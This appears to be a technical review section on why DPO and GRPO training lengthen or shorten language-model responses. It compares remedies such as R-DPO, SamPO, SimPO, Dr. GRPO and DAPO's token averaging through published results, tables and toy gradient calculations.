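The correlation between implicit reward and length matters if someone uses the implicit reward to make new training data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, with a method called DICE. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from a DPO-trained model and paired the answer with the highest implicit reward (the winner) with the lowest-scoring one. The winners were 1,031 characters longer on average. When they subtracted 0.023 from the reward for every character, the winners were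 21 characters shorter on average.

They then ran DPO on pairs chosen with different penalties, starting from Zephyr-7B-beta. The loss was the same each time.

| Penalty per character | Preferred minus rejected length | Answer length after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,031 characters | 2,570 characters |
| 0.023 | −21 characters | 2,109 characters |
| 0.046 | more negative | 876 characters |

These runs are close to a test with length-matched and length-reversed pairs, and they show that answer length depends strongly on the data. Changing only the selection of pairs changed the average length by a factor of almost three. The largest penalty, which favors shorter winners, produced very short answers, so DPO's loss has no fixed bias toward longer answers that overrides the data.

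Training on the matched pairs produced answers 18% shorter than training on the unpenalized pairs, but we can't calculate what share of the growth this represents without the starting model's answer length. Length could also still matter for particular kinds of prompts, because the pairs were matched only on average. The penalty also changed which answers won, so the two sets of pairs differed in content as well as length.

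### Evidence for a bias in the algorithm

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) make the main argument for an algorithmic cause in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. They argue that because DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, the margin is inflated when the preferred response is longer and too small when it is shorter. They conclude that DPO emphasizes long preferred responses too much and short ones too little.

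The first half of this argument holds when log-ratios are positive, as in the numerical example, but the conclusion about the gradient doesn't follow. Lu and colleagues' formula gives pairs with a larger margin a smaller weight, so an inflated margin reduces a pair's influence. The extra tokens do enlarge the bracketed part of the gradient, but for long rejected responses as well as long preferred ones. A bias toward longer answers arises only if something breaks this symmetry, such as the probabilities of rejected responses falling faster than those of preferred ones rise.

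Lu and colleagues tested their account on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 prompts for which GPT-4 ranked answers from several language models. They drew two subsets of 27,000 pairs, one in which the preferred response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu2-13B-SFT, on each subset and on the full data, using either DPO or SamPO, their modified loss. The table gives the average score over five benchmarks. The starting model averaged 49.7.

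| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred response always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

Training with DPO on pairs whose preferred response was shorter lowered the model's score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, from 37.2 to 6.0. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that DPO underestimates the reward in such pairs. But a model that had learned to answer very briefly would also score poorly, because IFEval includes instructions such as writing more than 400 words. The experiment measured implicit rewards and benchmark scores but not answer length, so it can't show which happened.

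The subsets don't isolate the algorithm's effect on length. Sorting pairs by length makes length a perfect predictor of preference, and any method that fits the preferences can learn that pattern. If DPO had a strong built-in tendency to lengthen answers, we would expect it to do so even when trained on the reversed pairs, but the DICE runs suggest the opposite.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive this differently, by differentiating the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses. They find that the derivative for the preferred response is $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ times as large in magnitude as the derivative for the rejected one. Long responses have tiny probabilities, so the loss seems to push up the probability of a long preferred response much more strongly.

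This factor disappears in the actual update. Training changes the model's parameters, not its probabilities directly, and the gradient of a probability contains the probability itself as a factor, which cancels the large derivative. In DPO's gradient formula, the derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size and opposite in sign. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also claims that these derivatives differ in size, which contradicts the formula. The probabilities of rejected responses may still fall faster in practice, but the cause must be something else, such as how the network generalizes from one response to another.

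The better evidence that DPO lengthens answers beyond the data's length bias is that answers grow even when the data is fairly balanced. Chen and colleagues describe the length difference between preferred and rejected responses in UltraFeedback as almost unbiased. From its 61,000 pairs, Lu and colleagues could draw 27,000 in which the preferred response was longer and 27,000 in which it was shorter, so each kind makes up at least about 44% of the data. Yet in six experiments by Liu and colleagues, DPO on UltraFeedback lengthened answers on AlpacaEval 2 by 8% to 41%.

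Preferences may still cause the growth when chosen and rejected answers have the same average length. A judge may favor step-by-step explanations or extra examples but reject enough other long answers to keep the averages equal. A policy that adds these explanations or examples to every answer will write more. The growth also depends on the setup. Liu and colleagues found that DPO lengthened Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers from 326 tokens to 393, while Lu and colleagues, using the same dataset and the same $\beta$, found 421 tokens before and 422 after.

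Later papers have mostly repeated these positions without new tests. Lamparth and colleagues (2026) describe DPO's length bias as a structural weakness of the algorithm, citing Lu and colleagues' argument and Park and colleagues' correlations. They also cite an experiment in which beam search, which looks for high-probability responses, produced extremely long summaries from a DPO policy. It did the same with a PPO policy, so the finding isn't specific to DPO's loss.

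### What the remedies reveal

Each proposed remedy changes a different part of the loss. If a remedy stops answers from growing longer, the part it changes may be the cause, unless the remedy also shortens answers for some other reason.

Park and colleagues add a length term to the margin, a method known as R-DPO:

$$\Delta_{\text{R-DPO}}=\Delta+\alpha\,\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)$$

Subtracting $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the original objective adds a length term to the DPO loss, so DPO learns less from pairs in which the preferred response is longer. With $\alpha=0.01$, a pair whose preferred response is 100 tokens longer starts with a margin of 1 instead of 0, which lowers its weight in the gradient from 0.50 to 0.27. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

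In one run on the dialogue data, standard DPO nearly doubled answer length within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate peaked there. With R-DPO, which adds a length penalty, answer length grew very little early on and the win rate kept improving. Park and colleagues suggest that standard DPO learns length first because length is easy to learn. R-DPO policies could also match the length of a standard DPO policy while moving further from the reference model, so the extra length is not simply a by-product of moving away from that model. But the success of a length penalty doesn't show what caused the growth.

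For each pair, SamPO randomly samples as many tokens from each response as the shorter one contains, and sums over only those tokens. With responses of 400 and 100 tokens, it uses 100 from each, so the longer response no longer gets a larger total just for having more terms. Sampling also cuts the longer response's contribution to the gradient to about a quarter, which weakens whatever the model learns about length from the data. This could explain why training on the reversed pairs did so little damage.

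SimPO replaces the sum with an average over tokens and drops the reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives its reward as

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

SimPO also requires the preferred response to win by a fixed margin $\gamma$. *SimPO* (2024) reports strong performance without exploiting length bias, but it is hard to tell from this result what makes DPO's answers longer, because SimPO makes three changes at once. Dividing by length also gives each token of a short response more influence, much as the original GRPO loss does.

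Liu and colleagues compared these methods with their own, LD-DPO, which leaves the log-probabilities of tokens unchanged up to the length of the shorter response and multiplies those of the remaining tokens by a factor between 0 and 1. They trained on UltraFeedback and measured the average answer length in tokens on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Start | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
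| Llama2-13B, base | 220 | 266 | 198 | 246 | 259 | 208 |
| Llama2-13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 461 | 471 | 484 | 449 |
| Llama3-8B, base | 167 | 235 | 155 | 194 | 200 | 144 |
| Llama3-8B, instruct | 326 | 393 | 318 | 374 | 368 | 308 |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 173 | 204 | 168 | 181 | 187 | 155 |
| Qwen2-7B, instruct | 373 | 437 | 365 | 430 | 399 | 356 |

SamPO removed between 9% and 59% of the length that DPO added, and SimPO removed between 11% and 74%. If unequal token counts were the main cause of the growth, SamPO should have removed most of it in every case. R-DPO and LD-DPO usually made answers shorter than their starting length, so they did more than cancel a bias. The change in length also depends on the benchmark. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, standard DPO shortened the Qwen2-7B instruct model's answers from 359 tokens to 321.

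Lu and colleagues report equally mixed results for their own method, SamPO. With Tulu2-13B-SFT, DPO lengthened answers from 262 tokens to 372, and SamPO reduced this to 339, removing 30% of the growth. A variant that averages log-ratios over tokens, then multiplies them by the mean length of the two responses, gave 283 tokens and removed 81%. This variant tests averaging more cleanly than SimPO does because it keeps the reference model. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, DPO caused no growth, but SamPO still cut answers to 375 tokens, so it evidently does more than undo DPO's lengthening.

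On smaller models, SamPO cut dialogue replies from DPO's 250 tokens to 113 but lengthened Reddit summaries from 54 to 70. SimPO's dialogue replies averaged 15 tokens, and some were just "Sure!". Removing the sum over tokens can thus strongly favor short answers.

One ablation by Liu and colleagues points to an asymmetry in the algorithm. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, DPO's answers averaged 393 tokens. Discounting the extra tokens of only the long preferred responses reduced the average to 352, discounting those of only the long rejected responses reduced it to 351, and discounting both reduced it to 308. The first reduction occurs because DPO no longer raises the probability of the extra tokens in long preferred responses as much.

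The second result is more surprising, because a pair whose rejected response is longer should teach the policy to be brief, and discounting the extra tokens might be expected to make answers longer. The explanation may lie in the pair's weight. DPO can build a large margin in such a pair by lowering the probability of the many extra tokens, and the weight then falls before the policy has learned much from the short preferred response. Discounting those tokens keeps the weight higher for longer. This matches the last row of the numerical example, but the ablation covers a single model and didn't record the weights.

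### Should the effect count as reward or optimizer?

Whether the reward or the optimizer makes DPO's answers longer depends on which reward is meant. The implicit reward is a poor choice because DPO defines it from the policy, so the policy is optimal for it however long its answers are. All growth would then count as reward-driven. Park and colleagues reason this way when they say that exploitation by the policy must come from the reward function.

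It is more useful to define the reward as the one that generates the labels under the preference model. If annotators favor longer answers, a policy that writes more is fitting their preferences, so the growth comes from the reward. The longer answers from training on GPT-4o's labels are an example. Growth that comes from the changing weights of long and short pairs is due to the training procedure, because it doesn't reflect a preference in the labels.

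Growth beyond the lengths in the data is harder to attribute to either the reward or the optimizer. If a separate reward model wrongly extrapolates that ever longer answers are better, and the policy follows it, the growth is reward-driven. In DPO, the policy itself makes this error, and there is no separate reward that an experimenter could hold fixed, so the same error counts as an effect of the training procedure.

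The remedies are also hard to classify as changes to the reward or to the optimizer. Lamparth and colleagues class R-DPO, SamPO and SimPO as changes to the loss, but note that R-DPO's ideal solution is the same as subtracting a fixed length penalty from the implicit reward. To separate the effect of the preference data from that of DPO, one could train a reward model on the same pairs, then train a policy against it with RL, using the same $\beta$ and reference model. Extra length that appeared only under DPO would have to come from how DPO fits the preferences, not from the preferences alone.

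## How does dividing the loss by response length change what the model learns?

The original GRPO loss divides each response's contribution by its length. The exact policy gradient doesn't, so any growth that the division causes comes from the optimizer rather than the reward. Liu and colleagues argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the division lengthens wrong responses in particular.

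### The length term in the GRPO loss

For a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, let $C_{i,t}$ be PPO's clipped term for token $t$ of response $i$, computed with the advantage $A_i$. Leaving out the KL penalty, GRPO maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\bigg(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}C_{i,t}\bigg)$$

On the first step after sampling, clipping has no effect, and the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

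Dividing the loss by response length replaces the advantage $A_i$ with $A_i/|y_i|$ in the plain policy gradient and changes nothing else. Suppose half the group is correct, so the advantages are +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. Each token of a correct answer then has a weight of 0.005 if the answer is 200 tokens long and 0.0005 if it is 2,000 tokens long. For wrong answers of the same lengths, the weights are −0.005 and −0.0005.

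Liu and colleagues argue from these weights that the policy comes to favor short answers among correct ones, because they get larger updates per token, and long answers among wrong ones, because they get a smaller penalty per token.

The same argument applies to a single decision to stop. Sequence averaging has the same effect as using the plain gradient with a response's score changed from $A_i$ to $A_i/|y_i|$. If a response has gone wrong and will fail whatever the model writes next, the actual reward is 0 whether or not it stops, but the modified score is negative and moves closer to 0 with every extra token, so the update makes stopping less likely. If the response will be correct either way, the modified score falls with every extra token, so the update makes stopping more likely.

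This only works in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. If the answers to a prompt are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero, and so is this part of the gradient.

### Removing the division

Liu and colleagues call their corrected version of the algorithm Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right." It no longer divides by response length or by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The code replaces each response's token count with a fixed number, such as the token budget, a method called constant normalization.

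They compared the two versions on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, using questions from the MATH training set and a 0/1 reward for the final answer. Only the normalization terms differed. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while under Dr. GRPO their length leveled off. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were also much shorter than GRPO's, as the argument implies.

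Length still rose with the reward under Dr. GRPO, which removes the division, so the division can't have caused that remaining growth. The reward could have caused it, if longer answers were more often correct. The comparison doesn't establish this, because Dr. GRPO still clips its updates and estimates advantages from small groups, which could also have affected length.

A second comparison used Llama-3.2-3B, in an experiment on whether further pretraining on mathematics makes a weak model easier to improve with RL. With GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, which resembles the pattern reported for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. With Dr. GRPO, length rose much less. Liu and colleagues warn that someone who saw only the GRPO run could conclude that long reasoning had emerged in Llama.

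The problem also occurs in PPO code. Liu and colleagues examined the PPO loss in five open-source code bases: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. They classed all five as normalizing by response length, although the PPO formula sums over tokens. They suspect that this practice comes from pretraining, where programmers pack text into fixed-length contexts, so averaging over the context divides by a constant. In RL, the same code divides by the response length, which varies. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero were both attempts to reproduce R1-Zero's results, and Liu and colleagues think their reports of growing responses, among others, should be re-examined.

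### What else changed in the comparison

Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, so the length term may not account for the whole difference. The other change is that it no longer divides by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues note that this division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, so removing it could also have affected length. A run that removed only the length term would show how much of the difference comes from that term.

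The changes also affect the size of the gradient. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and colleagues calculate that dropping the standard deviation shrinks the advantages by a factor of about 3 in a group of eight with one correct answer, and that dropping the length term enlarges the loss by a factor of 1,000 to 30,000. The second figure assumes that nothing replaces the length term. If the loss is instead divided by a constant of 3,000, the gradient for 600-token responses is about a fifth as large as under sequence averaging. Adam, the usual method for turning gradients into parameter updates, largely cancels constant changes in gradient size, so they are unlikely to explain the difference in response length.

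Dividing the loss by a constant doesn't cancel the greater influence of long responses on each update. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a trade-off in which Dr. GRPO has less bias than GRPO but noisier gradients.

Some of Liu and colleagues' data on DeepSeek-R1-Zero fit the argument less well. They gave 500 MATH questions to R1-Zero and to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it started from, and measured response length in characters, excluding truncated responses.

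| Responses | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Correct and wrong answers both grew about eightfold, and wrong answers stayed about 1.7 times as long as correct ones. If the length term had caused most of the growth, we would expect wrong answers to have grown by a larger factor. The evidence is weak in either direction, because RL turned most of the wrong answers into correct ones, so each group covers different questions before and after training. Liu and colleagues point out that wrong answers tend to come from harder questions, which take more work regardless of the loss.

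### A worked example

A toy model makes it possible to calculate the effect of the length term. The numbers below are an illustration, not data from a training run. Suppose a policy stops at each token with the same probability $p$, controlled by a single adjustable score, the stop logit $z$, with $p=\sigma(z)$. A response of length $L$ consists of $L-1$ decisions to go on and one decision to stop, so

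$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\log\pi(y)=(1-p)-(L-1)\,p=1-pL$$

Raising the probability of a response therefore raises $z$ if the response is shorter than the average length, $1/p$, and lowers $z$ if it is longer.

Suppose the model stops at each token with probability $p=0.01$, so its responses average 100 tokens, and we sample a group of four. Two are correct, with 120 tokens each, and two are wrong, with 50 and 250 tokens. Each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. If the four responses' contributions to the stop logit's update add up to a positive number, the update raises the logit and shortens responses.

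| Response | Exact term, $A(1-pL)$ | Term divided by $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 120 tokens | −0.2 | −0.0017 |
| Correct, 120 tokens | −0.2 | −0.0017 |
| Wrong, 50 tokens | −0.5 | −0.0100 |
| Wrong, 250 tokens | +1.5 | +0.0060 |
| Sum | +0.6 | −0.0073 |

With the same four samples, the exact rule shortens responses and the GRPO rule lengthens them. Only the directions of these changes are comparable, because their sizes depend on the learning rate. Under the exact rule, the 250-token wrong answer has the largest effect, and making it less likely means stopping sooner. The GRPO rule divides each response's loss by its length, so the 50-token wrong answer has the largest effect instead, and making it less likely means writing more.

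A short calculation shows when the two rules disagree. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the parts of the sums that don't depend on length cancel:

$$\text{exact: }-p\sum_i A_iL_i\qquad\qquad\text{divided by length: }\sum_i\frac{A_i}{L_i}$$

With 0/1 rewards, the exact rule shortens responses when wrong answers are longer on average than correct ones, as they are here (150 tokens against 120). The GRPO rule instead depends on the average of $1/L$, which gives short answers much more influence. By that measure, the two wrong answers are equivalent to two answers of 83 tokens each, so they count as shorter than the correct ones.

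Dividing by length can therefore make responses longer or shorter. If the 120-token answers were wrong and the other two correct, both signs would flip, and GRPO would shorten responses while the exact gradient lengthened them. For the division to cause growth in this model, the wrong answers must include enough very short ones, such as hasty guesses, to outweigh the long ones.

If correctness is independent of length, neither rule has an expected drift. The averages of $L$ and $1/L$ are then the same for correct and wrong answers, and the advantages sum to zero, so the terms cancel. Liu and colleagues argue that wrong answers get longer even when length makes no difference to the reward. The toy policy can't show this effect because it has a single stopping probability for all responses, so it can't stop early on good attempts and late on bad ones.

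A real network can do this to some extent, because its internal state may reflect whether an attempt is going well. We can model this by giving the toy policy one stop logit for attempts that will succeed and another for attempts that will fail, both starting at $p=0.01$. The exact gradient still changes neither on average. The GRPO rule now raises the stop logit for successful attempts and lowers the one for failing attempts by the same amount, so correct answers get shorter and wrong answers get longer.

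The change in average length is then proportional to $1-2c$, where $c$ is the fraction of attempts that are correct. Average length grows when fewer than half the attempts are correct and shrinks when more than half are. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* also describes low accuracy leading to longer responses and high accuracy to shorter ones. The paper describes the effect as minor in GRPO, because positive and negative contributions roughly balance within a step, and more serious in GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole responses. But in the two-logit example, average length can drift even when the contributions balance exactly, so rough balance may not be enough to keep the effect minor.

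### Do the numerator and the denominator both grow?

Fatemi and colleagues agree that GRPO lengthens wrong answers but reject Liu and colleagues' explanation. They object that lengthening a response increases both the sum of its token losses and the number that sum is divided by, so the division alone doesn't establish that long wrong answers are penalized less.

This is true of the value of the loss. When all ratios are 1, the average of $A_i$ over the tokens is $A_i$ at any length. But training follows the gradient, which in the toy example still varies with length. After the division, the 250-token wrong answer pushes the stop logit up by 0.006, and a 1,000-token wrong answer would push it up by 0.009. The total penalty on a wrong answer does not shrink as the answer gets longer, so "penalized less" is accurate for each token but not for the response as a whole.

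Under the exact rule, however, the push grows from 1.5 at 250 tokens to 9 at 1,000. The growing sum that Fatemi and colleagues point to is already part of the exact gradient. Dividing by length cancels most of that growth and increases the relative influence of short wrong answers, which push toward longer responses. The objection is a reason to reword Liu and colleagues' argument, but the bias remains.

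### The argument from the end token

Fatemi and colleagues base their explanation on a theorem about the end token instead of the length term. If a sampled response has a negative advantage and every earlier token is held fixed, making the end token less likely at the position where the response stopped reduces the loss; if the advantage is positive, making it more likely does. They conclude that a negative advantage is enough to encourage longer responses.

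The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a wrong answer also contains many decisions to continue, and the update makes those less likely too. In the toy example, the end token of the 250-token wrong answer contributes −0.99 to the exact update, toward longer responses. The answer's 249 decisions to continue contribute +2.49, toward shorter ones, so the net effect is +1.5 and favors shorter responses. For the 50-token wrong answer, the end token again contributes −0.99, but the other tokens contribute only +0.49, so the net effect favors longer responses.

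In general, a wrong answer pushes toward longer responses only if it is shorter than average. If correctness is unrelated to length, the effects of the end tokens and the decisions to continue cancel under the exact rule. This holds even when the stopping probability varies, because under any policy the stopping probabilities at all the points a response passes through add up to 1 on average. A parameter that raises or lowers all of them together therefore has no expected drift.

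The end-token argument might still hold for real networks if lowering the end token's probability after a finished but wrong answer generalizes to other finished answers, while lowering the probability of ordinary words mid-sentence has little effect on when the model stops. But that depends on how networks generalize, which the theorem doesn't address. The theorem also doesn't use the division by length and holds equally for Dr. GRPO, so it can't explain why Dr. GRPO's wrong answers are shorter than GRPO's.

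Another theorem in the paper compares two correct responses that have the same advantage but start with different tokens. The update to the first token steers the model toward one response or the other. If both first tokens are equally likely, the one that starts the shorter response usually gets the larger update, by roughly the ratio of the two lengths. The first token of a 100-token solution would get about four times the update of the first token of a 400-token one.

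This is close to Liu and colleagues' claim about correct answers, and it relies on the same division by length. Without that division, the ratio of lengths disappears from the theorem. In the toy example, replacing the two correct 120-token answers with one of 60 and one of 180 leaves the exact sum at +0.6, because their average length is unchanged. The GRPO sum moves from −0.0073 to −0.0018, closer to shortening, because each token in the 60-token answer now has three times the weight of a token in the 180-token one.

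### Training on only correct or only wrong answers

If wrong answers drive the growth in response length, a model trained without them should not learn to write longer responses. Two groups have tested this by leaving out one kind of answer at the update step.

The toy model gives a prediction to compare with their results. Suppose again that correctness is unrelated to length. Under the exact rule, training on only correct or only wrong answers leaves the stop logit unchanged on average. With the division by length and $p=0.01$, each correct answer with an advantage of +1 raises the stop logit by 0.037 on average, and each wrong answer with an advantage of −1 lowers it by the same amount. In ordinary GRPO these effects cancel unless the model can distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Training on only wrong answers removes the opposing effect, so responses grow longer. Such training can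 therefore reveal the effect of dividing by length, but it also exaggerates it.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) compared response lengths most directly in *RL in Name Only?*. They argue that GRPO with a 0/1 reward amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, which makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. To show this, they compared GRPO with versions of this fine-tuning that used only correct answers, only wrong answers, or both with equal weight. One of their tasks was Countdown, where a model combines three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. They sampled five responses per problem, with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

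For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on Countdown after training was 71% with GRPO, 66% with both kinds of answers, 54% with only correct answers and 0% with only wrong ones. The lengths of test responses changed as follows:

| Training | Correct responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | slight increase | fell at first, then rose substantially |
| Fine-tuning on both kinds | slight increase | fell at first, then rose substantially |
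| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | roughly constant | about as long as correct ones |

Nearly all of the growth in response length under GRPO was in wrong responses, even as their number fell. Samineni and colleagues attribute this to two features of GRPO together: it gives every token in a response the same advantage, and its loss divides that advantage by the response's length. The exact gradient also gives every token the response's full advantage, so only the division by length departs from it.

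The experiment varied which answers entered the update, not whether the loss was divided by length, so it shows that wrong answers contribute to the growth but not how. Harder problems could also explain part of the pattern. As training goes on, the model solves the easier problems, and the remaining wrong responses come increasingly from difficult ones, where it tries more combinations before answering. Tracking a fixed set of problems would rule this out.

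Equal weighting also makes the comparison with GRPO less exact. GRPO gives each wrong answer to a hard problem a small penalty. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the seven wrong answers has an advantage of −0.38, so the advantages sum to zero. With equal weights, the wrong answers together would count seven times as much as the correct one. If the loss also divides by length, this imbalance alone pushes toward longer responses early in training, when most answers are wrong.

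### One-sided training without the length term

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, came closer to isolating the length term. They used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and its 7B version, which already write long solutions, on 40,000 mathematics problems. They computed advantages from the full group as usual, then removed either the correct or the wrong answers before the update. For the 1.5B model, they repeated these runs with Liu and colleagues' unbiased loss.

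The paper doesn't report response length, but its accuracy results give an indirect measure of it. Mu and colleagues tested each model with limits of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens. A model that writes longer solutions should lose more accuracy under the tighter limit. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the 1.5B model on two sets of competition problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
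|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| GRPO, both kinds of answers | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| GRPO, wrong answers only | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| GRPO, correct answers only | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Unbiased loss, wrong answers only | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Unbiased loss, correct answers only | 3.7 | 2.6 |

Under GRPO, the score of the model trained on wrong answers fell more than that of the model trained on correct answers, by 1.5 points on AIME and 2.4 on AMC. With the unbiased loss, the differences were 1.2 and 1.7 points. If these drops in score track response length, the normalization terms explain about 20% to 30% of the difference, and most of it has another cause. The estimate is rough because it relies on one training run per setting and on benchmarks of 30 and 83 problems, though Mu and colleagues averaged each score over 64 attempts.

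Their account of negative training suggests that the other cause might be a more spread-out policy, which may digress more before it reaches an answer, whether or not the loss divides by length. Training on wrong answers spreads the policy out because it lowers the probability of failed solutions without raising that of any particular alternative, whereas training on correct answers concentrates probability on solutions that already work.

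Every trained model in the table also lost less than the starting model, including those that learned only from wrong answers. Their solutions probably became shorter overall, or at least more of them fit within 8,192 tokens, also the limit during training. The pressure to finish within that limit seems to have outweighed any push toward longer answers.

Wrong answers were also longer than correct ones in other runs with ordinary GRPO, but the results don't establish why. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *R²PO* that between an early and a late stage of GRPO training on the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, correct answers stayed at 212 tokens while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. The direction of this change fits Liu and colleagues' argument, but the measurement covers 100 questions, and at an accuracy of around 80%, only about 20 of the answers would be wrong. In *On the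 Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's wrong answers were also much longer than its correct ones after GRPO training with sequence averaging.

### Why the same loss can also shorten responses

Dividing the loss by length does not always make responses longer, because responses get shorter in many GRPO runs with sequence averaging. In *CodeReasoner* (2025), a study of models that predict what programs do, the model often wrote long, repetitive reasoning that ran into the length limit before RL. During GRPO training, its responses got shorter while the average reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8. *NGRPO* (2025) reports that response lengths on evaluation problems shrank steadily under GRPO, PPO and DAPO (a variant of GRPO with token averaging). In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses under plain GRPO shrank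 almost to nothing as the model learned to answer questions about audio without writing out any reasoning.

These results are compatible with the toy model, where both the exact rule and the GRPO rule raise the stop logit if correct answers are consistently shorter than wrong ones. In the code study, the long responses were mostly repetition that failed to finish. In the audio study, direct answers evidently earned at least as much reward as reasoned ones. Dividing by length could then speed up the collapse, because it gives the shortest correct answers the largest weight per token.

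Experiments with a vision-language model give some support for the dependence on accuracy. Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, sorted geometry problems by how often Qwen2.5-VL solved them in eight attempts, then used GRPO to train separate copies of the model on the easy problems (solved at least 75% of the time) and the hard ones (at most 25%). Training on hard problems made responses much longer with little gain in accuracy, while training on easy problems made them shorter and more accurate.

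Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the length term, arguing that hard problems produce more wrong answers and the loss favors the longer wrong answers. The number of wrong answers isn't enough to explain it, because GRPO's advantages sum to zero however many answers are wrong. The explanation works if the model can partly detect when an attempt is failing, as in the example with two stop logits, where length grows at 25% accuracy and shrinks at 75%.

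The exact gradient could also produce this pattern. Extra steps may increase reward on hard geometry problems, while on easy ones they mostly add chances to make a mistake. The small gain in accuracy on hard problems is some evidence against this explanation, since reward-driven growth should come with more correct answers. Repeating the training on hard problems with constant normalization would show how much of the growth depends on dividing by response length.

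## Do other ways of averaging the loss remove the effect?

Other averaging rules change response length, but not always in the same direction. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by response length, produced shorter responses than GRPO. Removing the same division from GSPO, a related algorithm from Alibaba's Qwen team, made responses more than 50% longer.

### The weight of one token

The table compares the rules on the group of four responses from the worked example. Two responses are correct, with 120 tokens each, and two are wrong, with 50 and 250 tokens. Under every rule, the advantage is +1 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones. Each rule multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability by a weight, which the table gives in thousandths for the first step after sampling. The last column gives the wrong responses' share of the total weight, summed over all tokens and ignoring signs.

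| Rule | Correct, 120 tokens | Wrong, 50 tokens | Wrong, 250 tokens | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence averaging (GRPO) | +2.08 | −5.00 | −1.00 | 50% |
| Token averaging (DAPO) | +1.85 | −1.85 | −1.85 | 56% |
| Constant normalization (Dr. GRPO), constant of 1,000 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 56% |
| GSPO | +2.08 | −5.00 | −1.00 | 50% |

The relative weights within a row matter most, because Adam largely cancels differences in overall size. Token averaging and constant normalization give every token the same weight, so for this group their updates point in the same direction as the exact rule's, which shortens responses. Sequence averaging and GSPO give a token in the 50-token wrong answer five times the weight of one in the 250-token wrong answer, and both lengthen responses.

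Token averaging and constant normalization differ when there is more than one group. DAPO's formula divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so a prompt with long responses gets less weight per token than a prompt with short ones. A little of the original bias also remains, because a long wrong answer increases the total and so lowers its own penalty per token. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for GRPO in the TRL library, describes DAPO's rule as reducing the length bias without eliminating it.

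Token averaging leaves a small bias. In the toy example with separate stop logits for successful and failing attempts, token averaging over a group of eight still pushes the two logits apart, but only about 4% as strongly as sequence averaging does. Averaging over a whole batch of prompts reduces the effect further.

### What DAPO's token averaging did

*DAPO* (2025), a report on an open-source RL system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that with sequence averaging, the policy learns too little from good long solutions and gets too small a penalty for bad ones, which often contain gibberish or repetition. In the report's runs, sequence averaging led to what it calls an unhealthy rise in response length and in entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are.

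The complaint about bad long responses is consistent with the toy model, where dividing the loss by response length removes most of the effect a long wrong answer has in training the model to stop sooner.

Token averaging did little for accuracy, however. *DAPO* added its changes to GRPO one at a time, training Qwen2.5-32B and testing it on AIME 2024. Token averaging raised the score from 41 to 42, the smallest gain of the five steps. By then the system included a penalty for responses close to the length limit, which restrains growth by itself. *DAPO* credits token averaging mainly with more stable training and healthier growth in length.

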